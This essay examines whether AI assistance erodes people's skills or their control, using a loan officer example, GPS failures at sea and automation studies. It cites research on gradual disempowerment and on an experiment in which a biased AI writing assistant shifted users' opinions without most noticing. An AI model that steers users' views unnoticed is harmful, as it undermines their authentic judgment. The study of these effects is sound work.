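# Loss of skill and loss of control as separate effects of AI assistance on people

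## What it means to lose a skill and what it means to lose control

People who work with help from artificial intelligence (AI) can lose skill, so that without the tool they do a job worse than they used to. They can also lose control, so that their own judgment no longer affects what happens. A person can lose either and keep the other, and evidence of a loss of skill is not evidence of a loss of control. Researchers study both losses in workplaces and classrooms, and writers on the long-term risks of AI worry about both across whole societies, often treating them as one process.

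One example is a bank loan officer who for years has read every application herself, including the applicant's income, debts and accounts, and what the money is for. Then the bank gives her an AI scoring tool that uses the same application to estimate the chance that the borrower will fail to repay, and recommends approving or refusing the loan. She still signs every loan. How the tool affects her depends a good deal on how the bank arranges her work.

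She may keep both skill and control. She reads the file and forms a view before she looks at the score. If her view and the score disagree, she goes back to the file and either changes her mind or overrules the tool. If the tool broke down, she could carry on without it.

Suppose instead that she stops reading files, and after a few years she can no longer tell a sound business from a failing one on her own. She has lost the skill but kept control. She sets the criteria that the tool applies, including how much debt is too much for a given income, how much risk the bank will accept, and whether a past bankruptcy rules an applicant out. She can check the results by comparing the tool's predictions with the loans that borrowers did and did not repay, or by sending a sample of files to an outside assessor, and she can reverse a result.

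A loan officer can also lose control while keeping her skill. If her bank tells her to clear sixty applications an hour, when reading one carefully takes her twenty minutes, she will click through the AI's recommendations. She is as good at assessing a loan as she ever was, but her work doesn't show it, because the bank makes almost exactly the loans it would have made without her.

Finally, she may lose both. She can no longer assess a loan, she has no say over the criteria, and she clicks.

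If the officer who sets the criteria cannot assess a loan, she may not recognise a result that she ought to reverse. This objection is fair, and much of the disagreement over loss of skill and loss of control comes back to it, but answering it requires some definitions first.

### Unaided skill and assisted performance

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a simple notation. Fan writes about learners, but the notation fits a loan officer just as well. K0 stands for what a person can do without the tool at the start, and K1 for what the same person can do without it after a period of use. The tester takes the tool away for both measurements. The quantity of interest is the change:

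ΔK = K1 − K0

Fan's idea of unaided skill includes how well the skill lasts and whether it carries over to unfamiliar problems, so testing the officer on familiar files the same afternoon would not be enough. Fan uses a separate letter, Y, for assisted performance, measured by the immediate output. In Fan's examples that output is an essay or a piece of code, and here it is the lending decisions the officer makes with the score on her screen.

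An example with invented numbers shows why the letters need to be kept separate. The bank tests the officer on old applications whose outcomes it knows. Before the tool arrives, she correctly sorts 80 out of 100 into loans that were repaid and loans that went bad. Two years later, with the score hidden, she gets 68 right out of a new, equally difficult set of 100. So K0 is 80, K1 is 68 and the change is −12. With the score visible, she gets 90. Her daily work has improved by ten points, but a manager who sees only that work can't tell how much she contributes to the 90. She might be catching the tool's mistakes, or she might be adding nothing to a tool that scores 90 by itself.

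Fan makes a similar complaint about existing data. Records of how people use AI contain tasks and outputs, but rarely a later test without the tool. Fan concludes only that the records cannot show whether AI is eroding skill across the population.

A fall from 80 to 68 is deskilling, the decline of a skill that the person already had. A trainee can instead fail to acquire skill. Suppose she starts at 50 and reaches 55 after a year with the tool, while trainees who worked without it reach 75. Her K1 − K0 is positive, so she has lost nothing, but she has missed most of what the year would normally have taught her. Nobody can detect this failure without a comparison group. Fan distinguishes the two cases by separating people whose ability in a domain is largely formed from those whose ability is still forming. One person can be in both groups at once, since a veteran business lender who moves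 to mortgages is a beginner there.

### Control, formal authority and felt control

A person has control over an outcome when it depends on her own judgment, meaning that the outcome would have been different if she had judged differently.

Say the bank lends to a bakery. Had the officer thought the bakery a bad risk, would the bank have turned it down? If she reads her files, yes. If she clears one a minute, almost certainly not. Whatever a proper reading would have led her to think, she had no time for one, and the loan would have gone out either way. (She could still refuse the odd application on a hunch, so her control is not quite nil. Control comes in degrees.)

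Whether the officer who sets the criteria has control depends on which decision is in question. She may never have looked at the bakery, but a different group of applicants would have got loans if she had set a stricter debt limit. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) run into the same problem with educational software in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, and their proposed framework first requires the researcher to specify the decision. A claim that someone has "lost control" is too vague to test unless it specifies which decision.

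How often a person agrees with a tool is very weak evidence of whether she controls the decisions. An officer who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may have judged all hundred for herself, or none of them. She controlled the 98 decisions if they would have changed had she judged differently. For a group, the test applies to the group's judgment rather than any one member's. When a credit committee votes seven to nil, no single member could have changed the result, but the committee still controlled it.

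Control in this sense differs from formal authority, the official right to approve, change or refuse a decision. Economists drew this line well before the current AI tools existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from "real authority", the effective control over decisions, and they build a model of how the two come apart. A superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. Each spends effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she does not and he does, she approves his proposal, since a blind choice of her own would probably turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

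E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, g(E) is what the effort of finding out costs her, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far his favourite project also serves her interests. The subordinate has real authority whenever she is uninformed and he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

The scoring tool takes the subordinate's place here. It always has a recommendation, so e is close to 1 and its recommendation determines the outcome for roughly 1 − E of the loans. An officer with twenty minutes per file might form her own view on nine in ten, leaving one in ten to the tool. With one minute per file, she might form her own view on only one in twenty, leaving nineteen to the tool. Her right to refuse is the same in both cases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates,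 and they note that an overloaded superior endorses many projects that are poor from her point of view.

The analogy is loose in places. A human subordinate, unlike a scoring tool, wants perks and a career, but α can still stand for the overlap between the target that the developers trained the tool on and what the officer cares about. The superior in the model behaves sensibly when she approves a proposal she has not examined, so loss of control does not have to come from laziness.

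*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management, applies the same distinction directly to AI. It describes how a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), for a sign-off to count, the person who approves must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upward. Otherwise, the approval may become a formality, and the person may be blamed for results she had no real power over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, lists slightly different requirements: information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

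Competence is the ambiguous item. The officer with the quota lacks time, while the officer who sets the criteria seems to lack competence, if that means being able to assess a loan. She may have enough of it if it means being able to read a table of default rates and notice that something has gone wrong. Neither list specifies which kind of competence is needed.

Felt control is a person's experience of being in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Borchers and colleagues point out that researchers may measure agency with surveys of how much control people perceive or with logs of what people do, and that the two need not agree. For example, a bank officer who presses "approve" four hundred times a day might feel that she is making four hundred decisions. Another officer, who set the lending criteria in January, might feel like a bystander in June even though loans go out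 every day on her terms.

### Who does the thinking and who decides

The difference between skill and control resembles the difference, within the work itself, between doing the thinking and making the decisions. Borchers and colleagues treat a learner's agency as decision authority, meaning who can initiate, veto or override an action. They distinguish this from activity, because a student can click, answer and persist all day in a course where the software makes every important choice. In one of their examples, a student enters goals into a degree planner and gets back an optimised sequence of courses. The software has already decided which trade-offs to consider and which paths to leave out, even though the student appears to be in charge.

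Their notion of authority covers more than formal rights. They argue that in a tutoring program, a prominent hint button, or a hint that appears by default after repeated errors, shifts effective control toward the system even though the student can still ignore it. A lending screen with "approve" already selected would presumably have a similar effect.

Fan adds a second allocation to this account, that of cognitive work, meaning who plans, generates, monitors, verifies and corrects. Fan also claims that the two allocations "can vary independently", which Borchers and colleagues do not claim. A learner with full authority to decide can hand over all the thinking, and a system that lays out every choice can still leave the thinking to the learner. At the bank, the officer might choose which applications to consider and make the final decision on each, while the tool writes the whole credit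 analysis. Or the bank's software might pick her files, set the order and the questions, and make the final decision by formula from her answers, while she does all the analysis by hand.

Fan supports the claim with these two possibilities rather than data, which is enough for a claim about what *can* happen. The claim doesn't yet extend to skill, because doing the thinking today is different from being able to do it next year. A hypothesis from the science of learning connects the two. It holds that the effortful parts of practice, such as recalling things and catching one's own errors, build lasting skill, so a tool that takes over the effort also takes over the practice. Fan regards this as well supported but not established. If it is right, skill depends mainly on who does the thinking and control mainly on who makes the decisions, so a workplace could take away one and leave the other.

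That would still not show that the two losses usually happen separately. If the officer lets the AI do her thinking for years, she might keep her authority but no longer know how to use it.

### "Enfeeblement"

Much of the writing on AI risk uses one word, "enfeeblement", for both losses. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, discusses it by way of E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people rely on a machine for all their needs but understand it less and less, until they cannot stop it from breaking down. Russell's own argument moves from loss of skill to loss of control. Civilisation has continued only because each generation learned it afresh from the last, which Russell estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of learning and teaching. Once machines can run things, the practical reason to learn disappears. Any one person may then see little point in years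 of hard study, and if everybody reasons that way, humanity as a whole loses its autonomy. The book's index has separate entries for the enfeeblement problem and the "autonomy loss problem", but they refer to adjoining parts of the same few pages. In an interview about the book, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes enfeebled people as having lost both their capabilities and their autonomy.

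A year after the book, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used "human enfeeblement" for a type of risk involving loss of skill, in which AI systems take on so many mental and physical tasks that human abilities begin to atrophy. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, then listed enfeeblement among eight hazards that might contribute to an existential catastrophe. In the main text, people delegate important functions to machines, know-how erodes, and humanity can no longer govern itself. The appendix nearly reverses the order. Organisations hand control to AI systems to keep up with competitors, people become economically irrelevant, and so they have little reason to acquire skills. The term therefore covers both loss of skill and loss of control, with opposite accounts of which comes first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still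 uses it, giving enfeeblement its own heading among the risks to society at large.

### Three views and four questions

Three views of how the losses are related run through the literature.

- People can give up skills and keep control, a position close to that of Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who hold that losing a skill need not amount to "situational disempowerment", their term for being moved toward false beliefs, value judgments that are not one's own, or actions that conflict with one's values.
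- Control depends on skill, because someone who cannot judge the work cannot tell when to overrule the tool.
- People can lose control while keeping their skills, whether through a quota at one bank or through "gradual disempowerment", the decline of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people they depended on.

Four questions of fact divide these views.

- Does unaided skill actually fall when people work with AI?
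- When an AI advises people, does the outcome still depend on their judgment?
- Does the feeling of being in control track the control that people have?
- Does losing skill cause people to lose control, or the other way round?

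## The view that people can give up skills and keep control

People have often lost a skill once a tool did the work for them, and mostly they have managed well without it. Most adults who carry a calculator are slow at long division, and this doesn't affect what they buy or how they vote. On the first of the three views, many of the skills people lose because of AI will be like long division. People will lose one way of getting something done but still decide what gets done, and they may even decide more than before.

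Someone who holds this view can admit that skills fade, because the view is only that a loss of skill is not, by itself, a loss of control. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that a person working with AI is often more capable but may become less capable without it, although it adds that pooled studies of earlier technologies are evidence against expecting such a decline.

### Situational disempowerment

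Sharma and colleagues give this position its most careful statement. They wanted a definition that they could apply to the record of a single conversation (they went on to apply it to 1.5 million of them). They therefore leave aside how much money or freedom a person has, and ask how she stands within the situation she is in. A prisoner and a millionaire have very different options, but either may understand her circumstances or be wrong about them, and either may act on her own values or on somebody else's. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

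- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not authentic to her values;
- her actions, or actions that others take on her behalf, do not fit her values.

An exchange with an AI system is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user in any of these directions. They use "values" to mean the lasting principles that shape how someone judges many different situations, rather than passing preferences. They also think each person has to discover her own values, so an AI that replaced a user's values with better ones would still risk disempowering her, however good its developers' intentions.

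Their example is a man deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. The AI might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or he might know what is there and think it matters, but the AI might push him, without his noticing, to believe that economic needs should override protecting it. Or he might see the forest accurately and want to protect it, but ask the AI to write his public comment because he is short of time. If the comment misstates his position, his beliefs and values are intact but his action is not his own. Each error can also run the other way, with the AI turning a supporter of the development against it.

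In the last case he has not lost any ability, because he could have written an accurate comment himself and still could. Sharma and colleagues conclude that situational disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. This kind of disempowerment and the loss of a skill can each happen without the other.

Their example of a harmless loss of skill is a navigator who can no longer find her position from the stars but now has GPS. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), a skilled celestial navigator can fix a ship's position to within about a mile and a half. GPS is normally accurate to within a few metres, even under cloud. On this definition, the navigator has lost only the skill, because her beliefs about where she is have become more accurate, her values haven't changed, and she can still take the ship where she means to go.

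Sharma and colleagues hold that deskilling disempowers someone only if the skill she lost was essential for seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to her or acting on her values. They do not claim that losing an essential skill always disempowers. This makes sense if disempowerment depends on outcomes, because the loss would still have to lead to a false belief, a value that isn't her own or an unwanted action.

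A person can avoid situational disempowerment and still lack control. Suppose the loan officer who clicks through a recommendation every minute happens to have a tool that shares her standards exactly. She believes the right things about the borrowers, and the bank makes the loans she would have wanted. She is not situationally disempowered, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring to someone else's judgment need not be disempowering, since children properly defer to their parents. But she has no control over the loans, because the bank would have made the same ones whatever she thought. Control also requires that her judgment determine some part of the outcome. The person using GPS meets this requirement if she commands the ship, because the ship would have gone to a different port if she had chosen one.

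### When the GPS fails

The example assumes that GPS stays available and that the crew can tell when it is wrong, and neither assumption is safe at sea now. In *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, Harding (2026) reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional techniques after disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, where jamming targets up to 1,000 ships a day. On 1 October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned that satellite positioning is no longer always available in some places, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

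*GNSS disruption at sea* (Arora, 2026) explains that jamming is usually noticeable because the receiver loses its position or sets off an alarm. Spoofing is worse because it is harder to notice. Someone transmits false signals, the receiver calculates a plausible but wrong position, and the bridge equipment can appear normal.

A loose cable can have much the same effect without an attacker. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), puts the ship about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The GPS antenna cable had separated within an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda. The receiver then estimated the position from the ship's speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current, and the autopilot steered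 by that estimate. For more than a day the officers held a false belief about reality, which is the first kind of disempowerment on the list.

Sharma and colleagues could reasonably reply that their exception already covers such cases. If a tool can fail without warning, the skill that would catch the failure is integral to accurate perception, so losing it does disempower. But on the *Royal Majesty* that skill was comparing instruments, not celestial navigation. Besides GPS, the ship carried Loran, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. According to Professional Mariner, the watch officer testified that he thought of Loran as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS.

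A near-grounding on the Great Barrier Reef happened in a similar way. A faulty GPS unit fed wrong positions to the bridge equipment, and no alarm sounded. The Navigator's *Taking action* (2025) recounts that the crew, the pilot and the traffic service ashore all failed to notice the ship leaving its planned course. The error was visible on the radar. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS nearly caused grounding in Great Barrier Reef* reports that another ship's radar echo had clearly separated from its GPS position more than half an hour before the pilot realised something was wrong. Most of the checks Arora recommends are of this kind, such as measuring radar ranges, checking landmarks by eye and reading the depth under the keel. A crew could do all of these even if nobody aboard could use a sextant.

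The reply works less well in mid-ocean, where there are no landmarks to measure from and the stars are one of the few independent checks left. In the written answer *Navy*, transport minister Hendy (2026) told Parliament that British seafarers still train in celestial navigation for deep-sea voyages. Most people who sail can therefore safely lose the skill partly because some professionals have kept it. The GPS example supports the claim that an individual navigator can safely forget the stars, but it would be a much bigger step to say that every navigator can.

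It is also hard to say when control is lost. If a crew has lost every means of checking its GPS but the GPS is right today, the crew's beliefs are true, so by the definition it is not disempowered. It would be if the cable came loose tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues can describe this case because they distinguish the *potential* for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. In their example, a doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor acts against what she considers her best interests. The crew is in the patient's position. Someone who thinks the crew has already lost control, before anything has gone wrong, will find the emphasis on outcomes too lenient.

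### Why a coder's lost ability may not matter

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomy by Design* with a different argument. They start from autonomy, the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, and consider it one domain at a time. A doctor might lose autonomy in diagnosing patients and keep it everywhere else. They divide autonomy within a domain into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in that domain, and authentic value formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences about it that are really one's own.

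On this account, losing a skill can by definition be a loss of autonomy, so the remaining question is whether that loss is bad. Buijsman and colleagues consider a programmer who, after long use of an AI coding assistant, can no longer write code as well by herself. They say this may be unproblematic if she now produces better code with the assistant than she originally could without it. In Fan's notation, her unassisted skill has fallen from K0 to a lower K1, but her assisted performance, Y, is higher than K0. She knows what she wants her program to do, and the assistant helps her achieve more of it.

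They hedge this claim with "may" and narrow it later in the paper. They argue that knowing how to code will stay relevant even if computers write most of the code, because it gives people the insight to tell whether a program works well, diagnose what is wrong with it and think of new things for it to do. So she can safely give up fluency in writing code, but not her understanding of programs.

Buijsman and colleagues worry far more about losing control over values, partly because a change in values is hard to see. They suggest that such a change is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They doubt that changes picked up from AI meet this condition. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased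 for or against it. The participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterwards both leaned toward the assistant's bias. Of the participants who already agreed with the bias, 10% detected it, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

The other reason is that values are hard to repair. Buijsman and colleagues write that competence can be restored, sometimes simply by taking the AI away. A person whose values have shifted has two inconsistent sets of values and no obvious way to tell which is hers. Taking the AI away doesn't help her choose, and she may not want to change back.

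Buijsman and colleagues also say that people can detect a loss of competence more easily, for instance by introspection. This seems too optimistic. A programmer who always has the assistant open gets few chances to find out what she can no longer do, and the same paper describes AI users who feel certain when they ought to have doubts. But competence is probably still easier to check than values. An employer can test whether the programmer can still write a sorting routine, but there is no equivalent test for whether her opinions are her own.

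They still object to losing some skills, even when people's values are safe. They consider a loss of autonomy in making decisions much more serious than a loss of skill in coding or mental arithmetic, and they distinguish AI from calculators. A calculator almost never fails, and when it fails badly the user can usually tell. AI systems are less reliable, and their mistakes are harder to spot. GPS falls somewhere between the two, which is perhaps why it is an easy example to accept.

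### Giving up a small task to pursue a larger goal

Buijsman and colleagues go beyond the claim that losing a skill can be harmless. They argue that depending on technology often reduces people's autonomy in one task but improves their autonomy in achieving higher-level goals.

Supporters of this view argue that people want most of their working skills for the sake of something else. A bank, for example, wants its officers to be able to read accounts so that it can lend to businesses that will last. Reading accounts takes hours. If a tool does it at least as well, an officer can spend those hours on decisions that matter more, such as which kinds of business the bank should back. Each of these decisions settles many smaller ones, so her judgment may affect more of what the bank does, even though she has given up a skill.

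In an invented example, the loan officer spends twenty minutes on each file, so she reads 24 in an eight-hour day, or about 5,300 in a working year. If the bank receives 50,000 applications a year, she decides roughly a tenth of them. Now she hands the reading to the tool and sets the criteria for the whole bank. Tightening the debt limit might turn 2,000 approvals into refusals, which she could not have done by reading files, however carefully. But she no longer decides about any particular bakery. She has exchanged close control over a tenth of the loans for loose control over all of them. That is a good exchange if she cares whether the bank gives people with an old bankruptcy another chance, but not if she cares about the bakery.

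*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to people who make decisions in complex and fraught situations. Delegating technical tasks can free their capacity for judgment, and if they deliberately cultivate that capacity, the loss of technical skill may turn into a gain in what the paper calls humanistic skills. The paper also warns that people will tend to delegate first whichever task frees the most judgment, and to do so every time, so they may get no practice at one narrow skill. It finds no sure remedy, because people often have good reason to use a system that frees a lot of judgment.

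The argument also requires that the freed hours go to the larger goal, which is often an employer's decision. The same tool that could let the officer set lending policy could also let the bank give her sixty files an hour. She must also be able to pursue the larger goal well without the smaller skill, and whether she can depends on how that skill helped her.

### Which of the loan officer's skills are essential?

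The officer who sets the criteria and has stopped reading files has lost some skills that clearly fall outside the exception. For example, she used to work out an applicant's debts as a share of income in her head, and now she would need a calculator.

Estimating whether a borrower will repay also seems to fall outside it, which is more surprising, since it was the centre of her job. In the invented test she did better with the score in front of her than she had ever done alone, so her beliefs about who will repay are now closer to the truth. She is like the navigator with GPS. (Buijsman and colleagues would be less relaxed. They treat finance professionals who reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI as a worrying case, because those people are supposed to keep watch over the quality of decisions.)

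Other skills clearly fall under the exception:

- She has to recognise when the scores have stopped being accurate. If the tool learned from years of low interest rates and rates then double, it may misjudge almost everyone, and she needs to see that in the repayment figures. This is a skill of perception.
- She has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether a bankruptcy ten years ago should still count against somebody. These are value judgments.
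- She has to turn her answers into rules that do what she intends. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six, and in doing so may act against her own commitment to fairness. Similarly, a rule about years at the same address might shut out people the officer would have been glad to lend to.

Noticing a system's errors is harder for a loan officer than for a ship's navigator. A navigator who doubts the GPS can check the radar right away. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a loan has gone bad, and she never learns whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

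Reading files is harder to classify as essential or inessential than navigating by the stars, which didn't influence where people wanted to go. The files helped the officer predict who would repay, but they also showed her what bankruptcies are like. One might follow a divorce, and another a bad winter for a café. After several years without files, she sees a past bankruptcy only as a box on a form. She may still have an opinion about how much it should count, but it is less clear what that opinion is based on. If reading files was forming her values as well as her predictions, it was essential, and neither she nor the bank had any reason to notice that when they gave it up.

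A serious objection to the whole approach is that the exception is only useful to people who can tell in advance which skills it covers. Recruiters seem to have had trouble doing so. In the interviews behind *Resume-ing Control* (2026), one recruiter "didn't notice" changes that an AI system had made to the rubric for evaluating applicants. The paper argues that when AI structures decisions in this way, recruiters have fewer occasions to reflect on them, and can lose the skill of choosing deliberately which decisions to hand over and which to make themselves. A few interviews can't show how common this is. But recruiters use a rubric much as the officer uses lending criteria, so she might believe that she had kept the essential skill when the tool was doing that part too.

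The best reply is that people can recover most lost skills, so they needn't predict perfectly which ones they will need. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible way AI can harm learners and, in principle, the most straightforward to treat, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. The US Navy did roughly this with celestial navigation. According to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The head of the Navy then ordered it back, and the Academy resumed lessons in 2015 with three hours in an existing navigation course, plus practice at sea on summer cruises. The Navy had misjudged which skills it could do without and corrected the mistake with a small amount of training, though three hours won't make anyone an expert.

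It could do so because a textbook and some capable navigators still existed, and because someone senior saw the need. A bank could likewise have its officer reading files again within a week. The reply is much weaker for the skill the recruiters were losing, because a person who no longer asks which decisions she should make herself is unlikely to ask for that skill back. Someone else, perhaps a colleague who still reads the files, would have to notice the loss.

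## The view that control depends on skill

On the second view, the officer who has stopped reading files has made a bad exchange, because she will eventually lose control as well as skill, whatever powers the bank lets her keep. She can still set the criteria and reverse a result, but both require her to judge loans, which she learned to do by assessing them. As that ability fades, she goes on making the same official decisions with less and less to base them on.

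The argument is much older than today's AI. It comes from industrial plants and cockpits, where engineers gave computers routine control decades ago and kept a person on hand in case something went wrong.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic case for this view, mainly using process plants. Engineers may want to replace a plant's operators because they consider them unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators are left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails. Automation removes the easy tasks that kept them in practice, leaving them with hard tasks that rarely come up.

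An experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one steady level to another with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argues that touch and timing deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. When he takes over, he may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He is also likely to be taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

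The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have ignored since. People also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long.

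Bainbridge reports a worry that follows from this view. The first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and later operators could not be expected to have those skills. A bank that introduces a scoring tool this year is in the same position, because all its supervisors learned by reading files. If the bank finds after two years that they catch the tool's mistakes, it will have learned little about how well their successors will do.

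Watching is also harder than it seems. Bainbridge cites studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge thinks another problem is more serious. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, he can't check each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard he should use. A fully skilled operator would face this problem too, so keeping people in practice may be necessary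 for control but not enough.

### From disuse to unchecked approval

Bainbridge's points, together with later work on how people come to trust machines, suggest a loop. At the bank it would run like this:

1. The tool assesses the loans, so the officer gets less practice.
2. With less practice, she has a weaker idea of what a good assessment looks like.
3. She notices fewer of the tool's mistakes.
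4. She trusts the tool more and her own judgment less.
5. She approves more recommendations without checking them, and so gets still less practice.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. That disuse weakens knowledge is, in Bainbridge's paper, an argument from how memory works in general. The studies of smooth and clumsy operators compared experienced people with inexperienced ones, rather than the same people before and after years of watching a screen. (Researchers have since tested this more directly, by taking AI tools away from people who had been using them.)

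The claim that weaker knowledge leads to missed mistakes also rests on argument, though a plausible one. Someone watching a process that must follow a particular course has to know that course. But an alarm or a second instrument can reveal an error that the person would have missed alone. Experiments can settle whether experts resist wrong advice better than beginners do, and researchers have run some.

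People who miss a tool's mistakes could plausibly come to trust it more. Suppose the tool makes a mistake that is visible in the file, such as counting a debt twice, in 10 of every 100 applications. The officer catches six of them when she is in good practice, and some years later she catches two. The tool is as bad as before, but it seems to her to make a third as many mistakes, so she has good reason, given what she can see, to check it less.

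Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested part of this view in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could break down in nine ways. Some students diagnosed and managed the faults by hand. Others had one of three computer aids. The first only gave a diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third did everything itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. To check most diagnoses, a student had to click open two to four readings.

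The aids improved the students' work. Only the most automated aid caused trouble when students had to return to working by hand, but uncritical reliance appeared with every aid. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues followed how trust and reliance developed over time, and found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a run of good performance did. They also review earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checking. An officer who can no longer recognise mistakes is in much the same position, because she has not noticed that her tool has been failing all along.

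There is less evidence that people who lose skill also lose confidence. Bainbridge observes that a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to, and that without this knowledge the job is both very boring and very responsible. She also mentions a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Whatever their motives, the operators were regaining practice they had lost to automation. People who notice their skills slipping may do the same, and then the loop would not start.

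The last step, from unchecked approval to less practice, is almost true by definition, because an officer who doesn't look at a file gets no practice from it.

Even if every step is real, the loop may level off before all skill and control are lost. Suppose the officer reads 100 files a week. She stops reading ten of them, and the resulting loss of skill leads her to stop reading five more, with each later drop half the size of the one before. The total approaches 20 files, so she still reads about 80. If each drop were nine-tenths the size of the one before, the total would approach 100, and she would end up reading almost none. Testing the steps separately can't show which of these happens, because that depends on how strong the steps are when they run together over months or years.

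Unchecked approval does not have to begin with a loss of skill either. None of the students in the first experiment had used the simulation before the study, so they had no long-held skill to lose, but they still relied on the aids uncritically. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that some wrong approvals came from people who had looked at the contradicting readings and either discounted them or failed to take them in. People can acquire a habit of deferring in an afternoon, though the loop may explain how the habit gets worse.

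### Losing track of the present situation

Many experiments in which automation suddenly fails measure something other than skill, though they are often used as evidence that people need to keep their skills. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use "out of the loop" for anyone who supervises or monitors an automated system instead of directly controlling it. The problems they say such a person can have include the decay of manual skill and the loss of "situation awareness", which means noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

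Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran the best-known experiment on this, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, some with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI that applies rules written by people. The experiment compared five levels of control: the person decided without help, the system recommended a choice, it acted if the person consented, it acted unless the person vetoed it, or it acted alone. After a while the system failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long the decisions took, how demanding the task seemed, and how well people understood the situation.

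People who had worked under full automation were slower to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand, and intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Reported workload did not differ. People with more automation still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working things out to passively taking them in. People do not forget how to choose a route during a laboratory session, so loss of skill is a poor explanation of the delay.

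Kaber and Endsley used a simpler task and ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the computer handed control back three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze and the students answered questions about what was happening. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But their awareness was higher when the computer had been choosing between options. The effect of automation therefore seems to depend on which part of the task the person gives up.

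The basic trade-off has nevertheless appeared in more realistic settings. At Idaho National Laboratory, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had people run a simulated chemical plant. With more automation, the plant ran better in normal conditions, but after a fault people understood less of what was happening and performed worse. The researchers had hoped to avoid this by letting operators choose which tasks to delegate. Giving operators that choice improved normal running, but they were no more aware of the plant's state and no better at handling faults than with a fixed, intermediate level of automation.

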